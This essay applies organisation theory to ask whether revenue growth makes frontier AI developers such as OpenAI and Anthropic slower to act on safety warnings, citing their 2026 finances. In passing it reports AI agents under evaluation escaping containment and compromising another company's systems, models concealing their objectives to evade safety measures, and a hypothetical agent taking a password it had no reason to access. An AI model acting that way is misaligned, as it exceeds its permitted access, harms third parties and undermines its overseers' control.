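# Why commercially successful AI developers may miss shifts in their risk environment

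## The claim and the terms it uses

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell little besides AI. Google DeepMind, another frontier developer, is part of Alphabet, which still earns most of its money from advertising. One argument is that these companies' revenue and growth make them slower to notice, or act on, signs that the dangers around them have changed.

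Calling a successful developer "slower" means slower than the same company would have been had it sold less, or than a rival that does sell less. Showing that a rich AI company overlooked a danger is therefore not enough to support the claim, since poor companies overlook dangers too.

### What the companies sell and how much they earn

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models. Individuals pay for subscriptions, and businesses also pay by use, when their own software sends requests to a model. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* named Claude Code, a tool that writes software, as the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. OpenAI started with consumers and has moved toward businesses. It has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026, and its president said in November that businesses now bring in most of its revenue, according to Landymore (2026),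 in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

Models go out of date quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, by the technology analyst Azhar (2026), takes this figure from the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. A developer that held back its new models for half a year could put much of its income at risk.

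The usual measure of size is annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales the sales of a recent month or quarter to twelve months. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources and is summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

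The table gives results for July to September 2026, which are firmer because the quarter is finished. OpenAI's figures come from leaked investor disclosures, reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
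|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Revenue against a year earlier | almost 3 times | about 12 times |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales, so the real gap in revenue is probably smaller than it looks.

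OpenAI almost tripled its sales in a year but still spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. That figure is based on its "adjusted" loss, which excludes share-based pay. This pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, the figure reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted profit also becomes a loss, of $567 million, once share-based pay and charges for matching its employees' donations are included.

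Investors have still paid for the growth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The same month, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though Forlini writes that it was struggling to fill the round by early December.

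Commercial success in this industry therefore has to mean high and rising revenue, users or valuation, but not necessarily profit. OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 is hard to classify under this definition because it was far larger than a year before, but had been flat for two months and was short of its own targets. Whether it counts as successful depends on the measure, so anyone arguing about how success affects people's judgement has to specify which measure those people use.

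### Risk environment, shift and warning sign

A developer's risk environment is everything that determines how much harm its systems could do or suffer. It includes the models' own abilities, attackers, users, rivals and law. Anthropic has published an unusually full list of its own risks, because American law requires a company that sells shares to tell buyers what could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's prospectus deal with risks. These include models taking harmful actions without human intervention, and people using the models to write malware or attack infrastructure. The company also lists its dispute with the US government, which began when it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance.

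A shift is a change in the risk environment large enough to call for different precautions. In the same prospectus, for example, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far their behaviour matches what their makers intend) "may decline as a result". If it does, the same test score that justified a release a year ago is weaker grounds for one today.

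A warning sign is information, available before any harm occurs, that should raise a reasonable estimate of the danger. It is still a warning sign if no harm follows, just as a smoke alarm set off by toast is still a reason to check the kitchen. After an accident, almost any old memo looks like a warning, so a fair judge would also look at similar memos that were not followed by harm.

### Four places where a warning can fail

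Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, a model that carries out software tasks by itself. In one test run, the agent copies a password from a file it had no reason to open. The company can miss this warning in four ways.

- Noticing: the test log records the copied password, but the agent completed its task, so nobody reads the log.
- Interpreting: an engineer reads the log and puts the episode down to a badly designed test.
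- Escalating: the engineer sees the danger and writes it up. Her manager, a week from launch, leaves it out of the summary for the committee that approves releases.
- Acting: the committee gets the full report and agrees that the agent needs a fix first. It gives the job to no one, and the agent goes out on the planned day.

From outside, all four look like a company that had the information and released the product anyway. But they need different fixes. For example, more testing would do little for the company whose committee already had the report.

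Two other situations look like misses from outside but are not. In one, the company knowingly accepts the risk. If the committee had believed the report, judged the danger about right and decided that the launch was worth it, it would have missed nothing. People may think that decision reckless or even criminal, but better information would not have changed it. Sociologists call this picture of a firm the "amoral calculator". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because earlier breaches did no visible harm. People in that process sincerely believe that they are safe.

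Accepting a risk and missing a shift are hardest to tell apart at the acting stage, where a usable test is to look for a decision. A developer accepted the risk if someone with authority judged the danger to be roughly as large as it was and chose to continue. It missed the shift if no one decided, or if the decision relied on an estimate that available information had already made outdated.

By this test, Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence than it first appears. It warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the company's leaders can hardly claim they never considered them. But lawyers write such passages broadly to protect the company from later suits, and a general warning does not show that any particular log reached any particular committee. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down the danger,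 mentioning extreme risks only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter.

In the other situation, nobody could have known about the danger, because no information about it existed before the harm. The boundary between the two situations is somewhat unclear, since a company can keep itself ignorant by not running a test. It seems fair to count a danger as missed if an easy and obvious test would have revealed it, and as unknowable if only a research breakthrough would have. If models become harder to measure, more future failures will come from unknowable dangers, and commercial success will have less to do with them.

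### The argument in five premises

The argument needs five premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. Money and warnings reach a developer from different parties. Customers and investors bring the money, while safety researchers, outside testers and governments bring most of the warnings. Customers who leave over a safety finding would count against this, as would investors who mark a company down for one. There is some overlap already: Anthropic expects that its quarrel with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts, although their worry there would be legal and political more than technical.

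2. Success makes decision-makers keep to their course and hear critics less. The premise would suffer from studies in which thriving firms change course as readily as struggling ones, and suffer more from studies in which poor results make managers gamble. OpenAI's flat autumn is a small natural test. If the premise is right, and if its managers judge themselves by recent growth, critics inside the company should have found them easier to persuade in November than in September.

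3. The way a firm is organised turns its decision-makers' attention to whatever the firm rewards. A developer whose leaders regularly delayed products at the word of a team that earns nothing would be a counterexample. Anthropic is a candidate on paper. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose, as set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Only a record of actual decisions could show whether the obligation changes what its leaders attend to.

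4. People inside the firm read the absence of disaster as safety. What would count against this is a company that tightens its precautions in quiet times, or one that demands fresh proof of safety for each new model whatever happened with the last.

5. AI developers have missed warnings for these reasons and not for others. Internal records that traced a missed warning to something else, such as competitive pressure, would count against it, and so would a commercially unsuccessful developer that missed the same warning. Each case needs its own explanation here, including the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of containment and compromised another company's systems.

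The absence of past disasters is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence. Barkett and colleagues call the inference from one to the other logically invalid, which is right if the conclusion is "we are safe". Suppose, however, that each release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of ten releases in a row without a disaster is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the releases carried no risk, it would be 100%. Ten releases without a disaster therefore favour "no risk" over "a 5% risk" by a factor of only about 1.7, which should barely move someone who had good reason to fear a 5% risk. This calculation also assumes that the tenth model is as dangerous as the first. When each model is more capable than the one before, the early releases are even weaker evidence about the latest.

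An organisation can mistake luck for safety without being commercially successful. Barkett and colleagues base their account on three disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA was a government agency under pressure from a launch schedule, with no growing sales to defend. If its managers could make this mistake, the argument about commercial success must also show that sales make the mistake more likely or harder to correct. This is plausible, because a product with many users quickly builds up a long record of uneventful use that also brings in money, so the people who took the risk are both reassured and rewarded. But this is a conjecture, and evidence that organisations drift toward disaster does not by itself support it.

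The argument also does not depend equally on all five premises. Success, structure and a clean record could each weaken the effect of a warning without the other two, so if one of those mechanisms were absent, the argument would be weaker but could still hold. The claim about AI developers is essential, because even if firms in general behave as the other premises describe, AI companies might have missed warnings for another reason. The phrase "and not for others" is probably too strong for any real organisation, where several causes act together. A more modest version would say that commercial success made some of the misses more likely.

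Even the modest version of the claim is hard to test on AI companies alone. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the two whose accounts are best known each grew nearly threefold or more in a year, so there is no obvious unsuccessful developer to compare them with. Older industries allow that comparison because they include many successful and many unsuccessful firms.

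## Where an AI developer's money and its warnings come from

Premise 1 is that a developer gets its money from one set of parties and most of its warnings from another. Organisation theorists call the outsiders who matter to a firm's work its task environment. The term usually covers customers, suppliers, competitors and regulators. It goes back to Dill's 1958 study of how freely managers acted in two Norwegian firms.

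Dill argued that a firm's behaviour depends both on what comes in from outside and on whether people inside interpret it as a task. An order for a thousand subscriptions is a task as soon as it arrives, because someone has to open the accounts and send the bill. A paper showing that a model will help to write malware becomes a task only when someone decides that it calls for work and who should do it. Warnings are therefore at a disadvantage to orders, even in a firm with no money.

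According to *Performance and Autonomy in Organizations*, managers also do not try to identify every force around them, because a full search would cost too much. The paper adds that good performance may help an organisation gain autonomy. If the same holds in AI, a developer with good results is freer to disregard outsiders, including those who warn it.

### Changes that begin among outsiders

Some changes start in dealings that don't involve the firm. In *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, Emery and Trist (1965) used "causal texture" to mean the way the parts of an environment affect one another. They described four ideal types and thought most organisations face a mixture of them.

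- In a placid, randomised environment, good and bad things stay put and lie scattered at random. An organisation can only do its best locally and learn by trial and error.
- In a placid, clustered environment, things hang together, so that one can be a sign of another. Survival now depends on knowing the surroundings and having a plan.
- In a disturbed-reactive environment, several similar organisations want the same position, and each has to allow for the others' countermoves.
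- In a turbulent field, the ground itself is moving. Changes come from links between outside parties as well as from rivals, and the effects of an action may grow with distance.

Emery and Trist gave three causes of turbulence: organisations so large that their own actions set off changes around them, closer ties between business and law, and heavy reliance on research to stay competitive. Frontier AI has all three, though the label is loose enough to fit almost any period. Emery (1980), in *This Week’s Citation Classic*, wrote that the phrase "turbulent environment" had caught the eye, "if not much more".

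Their main example was a British canning company with about 65% of the market for one canned vegetable, a share that had been fairly stable since before the war. Expecting this to last, the company put several million pounds into an automated factory that could make only long runs of its traditional product. During construction, the last postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended, cans became cheap, and new small firms began canning imported fruit. The growth of frozen food had meanwhile left large crops of the company's vegetable that were unsuitable for freezing but good enough to can, and the small firms bought them cheaply to keep their machines working in winter. Supermarkets then ordered from these firms for their house brands, which grew within three years from under 1% of the market to more than half.

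The company's managers, whom Emery and Trist thought able but traditional, saw the connection too late. Their steady sales had given them no reason to study the tin trade or the fruit canners, and nobody in those businesses had any reason to warn them. This is one case, picked to illustrate an idea, but it suggests that self-interest may not keep a firm alert even to threats to its own revenue. A threat to people outside the company might never have appeared in its accounts.

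The equivalent for an AI developer might be a model with slightly better coding skills, a free tool that lets anyone run hundreds of copies at once, and a newly published flaw in common server software. Each could look minor to whoever is watching it, even though the three together let an amateur attack thousands of companies.

Organizations that don't seek profit can make this kind of mistake too. Emery and Trist also studied Britain's National Farmers Union, whose headquarters had lost touch with its branches. People in the union heard about large changes in farming but interpreted the news as if it were about the old situation.

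### Plenty, change and uncertainty

In 1984 Gregory Dess and Donald Beard proposed three dimensions for describing an industry's environment. Munificence is the abundance of the resources firms need to survive and grow. Dynamism is how much and how unpredictably conditions change. Complexity is how many different outside elements a firm must deal with and how widely they are spread. Researchers commonly estimate munificence from the trend in an industry's sales and dynamism from the scatter of sales around that trend.

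Such estimates don't measure danger. Suppose an industry's sales rise by exactly $5 billion every quarter for two years. A straight line fits the figures perfectly, so measured dynamism is zero, even if in that time the industry's AI models went from never breaking into a test network to doing so every time. Managers who use sales to judge how fast their world is changing would also miss that change.

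The dimensions are also hard to separate. Harris (2004), in *Organizational Task Environments*, tested them on a large sample and found that different measures of the same dimension agreed, but that the three dimensions were not properly distinct. This matters for the argument about success because plentiful money and rapid change have arrived together in frontier AI. When a rich developer misses a warning, money may have made it less attentive, or conditions may have changed too fast for anyone to keep up.

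Milliken (1987) divided managers' uncertainty into three types and thought that failing to separate them might explain some of the confusion in earlier research. A developer wondering about attacks by its next model could face any of the three.

- State uncertainty is about what will happen in the environment. Will the model be able to break into well-defended networks?
- Effect uncertainty is about what a change will do to the organisation. If the model can do this, will the company face lawsuits or lose customers?
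- Response uncertainty is about what the organisation could do and what would follow. Would a month's delay make the model safer, or only send buyers to a rival?

The second type, effect uncertainty, concerns how events will affect the firm. Managers may be quite sure, perhaps correctly, that an attack on strangers would do their own company little harm. They would then have almost no effect uncertainty about a very large danger.

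Response uncertainty can make people less likely to notice a danger. Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, argued that people see the events they feel able to do something about. If so, commercial success should help, since a rich company can do more. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI used 3 million hours of GPU time to investigate the Hugging Face incident and that its AI agents went through more than 7 billion logs. Most poorer companies could not have searched on that scale, but OpenAI's search came after the harm had occurred.

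### Who controls what a developer needs

Resource dependence is the theory that organisations pay most attention to those who supply the resources they need. Pfeffer and Salancik set out the standard version in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They built on a rule by the sociologist Richard Emerson. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* writes it as P(BA) = D(AB), meaning that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A depends more on B when A wants what B controls more, and less when A can get it elsewhere more easily. For organisations, Pfeffer and Salancik turned the rule into three steps.

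1. Ask how important the resource is. This depends partly on its share of everything the organisation buys or sells, and partly on its criticality, meaning whether the organisation could keep going without it. As Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, points out, something that makes up a tiny part of costs can still be critical.
2. Ask how much say the supplier has over who gets it. Every organisation needs electricity, but an electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so it has little control over its customers.
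3. Ask whether the organisation could get the resource from someone else.

A supplier that scores high on all three has a lot of control. A maker of scarce AI chips may come close if a developer cannot train models without its chips, the maker decides whose order to fill first, and no other chip is as good. A single subscriber paying $20 a month has almost no control, because the developer would not notice the loss and can find another, but subscribers who left together would have more.

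The table applies this to a typical frontier developer and adds what each party is in a position to notice. "Compute" means computing capacity.

| Party | What it supplies | Warnings it can give | What it can withhold if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | Revenue | Faults in daily work, such as an agent deleting files | Renewals and new orders |
| Free users | Usage data, an audience for ads, future subscribers | Harm in private use, such as bad medical advice | Their attention, though one user hardly counts |
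| Investors | Money to cover losses and build data centres | Doubts about lawsuits, costs or management | The next round of funding |
| Compute suppliers | Chips, data centres, cloud services | Unusual activity on their machines | Capacity, or an early place in the queue |
| Regulators | Permission to operate | Government test results, news of attackers, incidents elsewhere | Permission, where the law lets them |
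| Outside researchers | Knowledge and credibility | New ways round safeguards, unexpected abilities | Cooperation, and private notice before they publish |
| Attacked third parties | Usually nothing | Traces of an attack in their own systems | Little, though they can sue or go public |
| General public | Legitimacy | Complaints, protest, falling trust | Political support |

Customers, investors and compute suppliers can all hurt a developer by leaving, but they are best placed to notice problems with the product, the finances or their own machines. Outside researchers and companies that have been attacked often have the best evidence of danger to others, but they have little they could withdraw from the developer. The premise therefore seems about right for ordinary warnings.

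A warning also gives researchers little bargaining power over a developer. Pfeffer and Salancik counted information as a resource, but a researcher who has found a dangerous fault can use the finding as leverage only by withholding it, which means giving no warning. Researchers can refuse only the courtesy of telling the company before they tell everyone else.

Public disapproval has a similar weakness. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) explains that Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy mattered mainly when whoever conferred it also controlled information or material resources. An attacked company's power depends largely on the courts, and Forlini describes the law as unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are an extension of the company or entities in their own right.

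The table leaves out rivals because they supply a developer with nothing, but they can be a source of warnings. After the Hugging Face breach publicly embarrassed a competitor, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same kind of thing. It already had this evidence but had not looked for it until the breach prompted the search.

The theory also covers power inside the firm. Departments gain influence when they manage what the firm most urgently needs from outsiders, so a developer short of chips will listen to whoever can get them. Nienhüser adds that a dominant department may not want everyone to know about an outside change that would threaten its position. If most of a developer's customers bought its coding agent, for example, the people who run that product would have the influence and the motive to play down a report that the agent was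 unsafe.

Firms can also deflect demands instead of meeting them. Wry and colleagues list tactics from the book such as restricting information, hiding controversial actions and blaming others. Nienhüser describes another tactic, defining the criteria outsiders use to judge whether the firm has met their demand. A developer that writes its own safety tests and sets its own pass marks is well placed to do this, whether or not anyone there intends it.

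Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles in leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book. Of these, 1,442 mentioned it only in passing and 88 tested its arguments. The book's predictions did well overall, though results for boards of directors were mixed. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more critical of the original evidence, which compared whole industries instead of firms. Pfeffer and Salancik reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, a practice American law had banned since 1914. The pattern probably arose because their industry categories were so broad that drug makers and paint makers both counted as "chemicals".

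Most of these tests were about mergers, alliances, boards and changes of chief executive. They support the idea that firms arrange themselves around those they depend on. The claim that firms disregard a safety warning from someone they do not depend on goes further, and Nienhüser finds that the theory has no systematic account of when an organisation complies with a demand and when it tries to avoid one.

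### When the developer's own model is what changed

The most important change in a developer's risk environment may come when it finishes training a model that can do something no earlier model could. No outsiders have used the model yet, so none can warn about it. The first sign will probably be a test result, read by people on the company's payroll. Premise 1 fits this case badly because any separation between money and warnings is between departments of the same company.

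Weick's work bears on whether such a result is an external sign at all. He argued that people in organisations "enact" part of the environment they face, meaning their own actions create some of the conditions they then have to deal with. Suppose a gauge in a chemical plant shows an unexpected rise in temperature. The operator might tap the gauge, call the supervisor or carry on with a tea break. Neither the reading nor this first reaction is enactment, but the reaction produces a new situation, and from then on the operator is dealing partly with something he created.

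An AI developer builds both the model and the tests used to measure its risks. Its staff choose which abilities to test, how hard to push the model and what score should cause alarm. They are unlikely to test for a misuse that nobody has thought of, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

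Even so, once training is over, the model either can or cannot break into a given network, whatever the company believes. It seems sensible to treat a test result as external to the extent that the testers could not have changed it without changing the model. By that standard, a successful break-in during a test is strong evidence, because it happened regardless of where the testers set the pass mark. Passing a safety test is weaker evidence, because the model would also have passed a less demanding one.

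Testing can cause harm. Weick described a trade-off between dangerous action that produces understanding and safe inaction that leaves people confused. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, so an attempt to learn about the risk caused some of the damage.

A company's public statements also shape what it later notices. Weick argues that people who make a public, irrevocable choice justify it, and that their justifications become assumptions nobody checks. His example was the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. Management had announced that it had corrected every safety violation identified in a 1982 report. People at the plant then took safety for granted while it deteriorated, and management eventually disconnected the refrigeration that kept the toxic chemical cool. A developer that has publicly declared a model safe may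 likewise take its safety for granted when it reads the next worrying log.

Weick later changed his emphasis. In *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster* (2010), he concluded that the normal link between thinking and acting had broken down there. In his account, people had few doubts, rarely updated their ideas and often acted mindlessly. That makes Bhopal a less clear example of enactment.

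### Parties that can make danger expensive

Premise 1 needs narrowing to dangers that fall mainly on people who are not customers, because customers do punish unsafe products when they are the ones at risk. A bank whose coding agent leaked the bank's own data would have good reason to change supplier, and any developer that wanted to keep banks as customers would work hard to prevent such leaks. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower argued that customers steer what established firms invest in, and in this case customers would steer investment towards safety. But the bank would have much less reason to leave if the same agent broke into a stranger's server.

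OpenAI's results fit the narrower version. The company's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter of the Hugging Face incident, so any loss from the incident was too small to stop rapid growth. Customers may still have cared about the incident, since revenue might have grown faster without it.

Investors might give better warning, because they have to think about lawsuits and reputation. Forlini wrote in August that OpenAI's handling of the incident would probably affect its share price when it listed. The direct cost was small. Experts she consulted put the computing for the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, some or all of which may have come from an existing research budget. OpenAI took in about $4.5 million an hour in the third quarter, so even the highest estimate is less than four hours' revenue. Anthropic had found three cases of its own and still raised a record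 sum from investors in November. The investors may have thought the cases minor, or have liked how the company dealt with them.

The larger effect on OpenAI may have been delay. One of its engineers told a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Delay is a serious disadvantage for a company whose models go out of date quickly, and the slowdown suggests that danger to outsiders can change a developer's plans once the harm is public. It is weaker evidence that an unpublicised warning would have had the same effect.

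Regulators could restore the link more completely than customers or investors, since a company cannot get permission to operate in a country from anyone else. This depends on the second of Pfeffer and Salancik's steps. An agency with no legal power to stop a release is like the electricity company that has to sell to everyone, though requiring developers to admit outside auditors would at least improve what the agency knows. A government with power over a developer also might not use it to encourage caution. In Anthropic's dispute over military use, the government wanted fewer limits.

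Insurers have a reason to look for new risks, because they would pay for some of the harm, including harm to people who have no dealings with the developer. They could raise premiums or refuse cover before anything went wrong, which would give the developer a financial reason to respond. But an insurer needs a record of past losses to set a price, and a new model with new abilities has none. Commercial success could also weaken insurers' influence, because a developer that has just raised tens of billions of dollars could decide to carry the risk itself, unless the law or its customers required insurance.

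Recruits and research staff may have more influence than any of these in the short run. Leading AI researchers are scarce, a developer cannot do without them, and they can leave for a rival. They also understand the warnings, but their interests are mixed. Forlini reports that OpenAI's planned listing could bring its employees and executives payouts of millions or even billions of dollars. A researcher who is worried about a launch may also own shares whose value depends on it, and will find it easiest to speak up when doing so does not put those shares at risk.

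## How success makes firms keep to their course

Premise 2 is that success makes a developer more likely to hear a warning and carry on as before, because it makes decision-makers keep to their course and listen less to critics. Researchers have tested parts of this on airlines, hospitals, computer makers and students. They looked at how firms respond to changes in their markets, and firms may respond differently when their products become more dangerous.

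### When a firm starts looking for something better

Much of this research builds on *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963. They argued that managers lack the time and information to keep looking for the best course. Instead, managers set an aspiration level, the performance they will treat as satisfactory, and compare their results with it. If results fall short, they begin problemistic search, looking for new courses of action that might close the gap. If results are good enough, they mostly carry on. Greve (2003) built on this theory to explain how managers set goals and respond to their firm's performance.

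An aspiration level can come from the firm's own past or from the results of its peers. Researchers often describe the first kind with a simple rule:

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1−a)·P(t−1)

Here A is the aspiration level, P is performance, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the old aspiration keeps. If a is close to 1, managers are slow to get used to better results.

Suppose a is 0.5, so that each year's aspiration is halfway between last year's aspiration and last year's revenue. A firm starts with both at 10, and its revenue over the next five years is 20, 40, 80, 80 and 80. Its aspiration in year 2 is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. The right-hand side of the table shows the same rule applied to a firm with identical revenue whose managers judge themselves by growth. It assumes that revenue was flat before the example starts.

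| Year | Revenue | Aspiration for revenue | Gap | Growth | Aspiration for growth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | +25 | 100% | 50% | +50 |
| 3 | 80 | 27.5 | +52.5 | 100% | 75% | +25 |
| 4 | 80 | 53.8 | +26.3 | 0% | 87.5% | −87.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 66.9 | +13.1 | 0% | 43.8% | −43.8 |

Growth stops after year 3, and the managers who look at growth start searching in year 4. The managers who look at revenue stay satisfied and never search, because the gap between revenue and their aspiration halves each year without reaching zero. Revenue could even have dropped by almost a third in year 4 and still been above their aspiration.

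OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 could be either firm. Its revenue was far higher than a year earlier, but had stopped growing and was below both the company's own targets and Anthropic's revenue. Investors in this industry pay for growth, so OpenAI's managers probably watch growth. If so, success keeps them content only while revenue is growing.

Cyert and March thought that in problemistic search, people look first near the symptom of the problem and near what they already do. If the symptom is slow sales, managers will look at prices, features and new customers. A report that the next model is unsafe won't help sales, and may hurt them by delaying a launch, so a bad quarter won't necessarily make managers more willing to listen to safety researchers. Problemistic search would turn up dangers only if the company had an aspiration level for safety, such as a limit on unfixed serious faults,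 and noticed when it fell short.

Cyert and March also described slack, the spare resources that build up in a firm in good times. A firm with slack can absorb a loss without changing anything, which makes it less sensitive to bad news. But slack pays for projects that this year's sales couldn't justify, and safety research is often one of them. So a rich developer may be better at finding dangers but under less pressure to act on them. Revenue is a poor guide to slack, however. OpenAI, for example, was losing money, so its spare resources came from investors, who could stop supplying them.

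### How strong the pattern is

*The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) describes five earlier studies in which organizations that performed better changed less. For instance, furniture and software firms that outperformed their industry from 1980 to 1984 were less likely than others to change strategy in the next two years. Researchers found similar patterns among 450 Californian hospitals and among airlines, semiconductor producers and radio stations.

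Larger reviews find a weaker link between performance and change. *Unfinished business* (2023) pooled 205 studies with about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. The further performance fell below the aspiration level, the more firms did in response, such as changing strategy, taking risks or spending on research. The correlation was only −0.076, so shortfalls accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in what firms did. Above the aspiration level, the paper found no reliable overall relationship. It also sorted the studies by the direction of their result and averaged each group separately. The average correlation was 0.087 in studies where firms did more as performance improved and −0.077 in studies where they did less. This split is less informative than it looks, because sorting the studies this way was bound to produce one positive average and one negative.

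Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, combined 263 estimates from 156 studies. Their averages ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the performance measure and the kind of aspiration level. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a review of 113 studies, also reports that results often conflict, and suggests that this is largely because the studies cover different conditions and kinds of action. Effects could therefore be strong in some settings even though the averages are small.

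They also suggest another reading of the studies of single industries, which generally compared firms across the whole range of results, from bad to good. If firms in trouble change a lot and all other firms change about equally little, a researcher would find that success goes with persistence, even though the whole pattern came from the firms in trouble. In that case, a developer whose revenue had grown twelvefold would be no more resistant to change than one that had just met its target, and lower sales would make a developer more responsive only if they fell below its managers' target.

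Some responses to poor results are also gambles. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, predicts that to escape a loss, people will take risks they would refuse to take for a gain. A developer that missed its sales target might release a model with less testing. It would have changed course faster than a comfortable rival, but made things worse. This is a serious problem for premise 2. The argument depends on success being worse for safety than failure, and showing that successful firms change less does not establish that.

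### Airlines and truckers after deregulation

Most of the earlier studies did not cover sudden changes in a firm's surroundings. Audia, Locke and Smith studied two such changes, the deregulation of the US airline and trucking industries. The government controlled prices and entry in the airline industry from 1938 to October 1978 and in trucking from 1935 to 1980. Under these controls, airlines competed mainly by adding flights to their existing routes and improving service. After deregulation they had other options, such as sending passengers through a hub airport or offering basic service at a low fare.

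The researchers followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms for five years before and five years after deregulation.

1. They measured past success by return on sales (profit as a share of revenue), compared with the industry median and averaged over the five years before.
2. They measured strategic persistence, the tendency to keep to an established course after conditions have changed, by how little seven ratios moved in the five years after. Marketing cost per mile was one of the ratios for airlines, and average load was one for truckers.
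3. They then subtracted each firm's performance before deregulation from its performance afterwards.

They controlled for firm size, business mix, and whether the firm had just changed its chief executive. The effects in the table are standardised, so the first figure means that an airline one standard deviation more successful than another before deregulation was about 0.83 standard deviations more persistent after it.

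| Effect | Airlines | Trucking firms |
|---|---|---|
| Past success on persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Persistence on change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 |

The last figure is only borderline statistically significant. The airline results are much stronger but come from 25 companies, and the largest airlines were also the most persistent, so the effects of size and persistence are hard to separate in such a small group. Among trucking firms, past success explained an extra 5% of the variation in persistence, and persistence explained an extra 2% of the variation in how performance changed.

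Persistence may not have caused all of the decline, either. Firms that have done unusually well have more room to decline, and some of their good results were probably luck. In trucking, the later change in performance had a correlation of −0.44 with past success but only −0.12 with persistence. The researchers did not control for past success when they estimated the effect of persistence on performance, so their estimate may include some decline that happened only because good luck ended. They do cite other evidence that persistence can be harmful, from separate studies of railroads, savings and loan associations and liberal arts colleges in which organisations that kept to old strategies after large changes did worse.

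Persistence can also be sensible. Rasmusen (1992) argues that the more successful a firm is, the more it should demand of an innovation before accepting it. In the simplest case, a method that would earn 60 is an improvement for a firm that now earns 40 but a loss for one that earns 100. A developer could reject a safety measure that would cut its sales for the same reason. It would then be accepting a risk rather than missing one. The decision might even be in the company's interest, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

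### What successful players did in a business game

Company records do not show what managers were thinking, so Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 168 final-year university students each played the founder of a mobile phone company in a computer simulation. Players had 13 rounds, each representing a year, to raise their market share from 7% to 25%. The researchers randomly assigned players to low, moderate or high success, which they produced by giving some players more detailed advice at the start.

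For the first eight years the market grew by 20–30% a year. Players did best by entering new regions, buying radio capacity and spending more and more on advertising and sales staff. Then the simulated government let companies compete across regions, and growth slowed gradually to 12–14%. After that, spending more on advertising and sales staff brought in few subscribers and reduced profits, while cutting prices and forming alliances worked well. Players received several warnings of the change and official notice a year ahead.

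Players could also buy information at $25,000 per purchase. The options included the opinions of executives who had supported the founder in the past and those of executives who had questioned his judgement.

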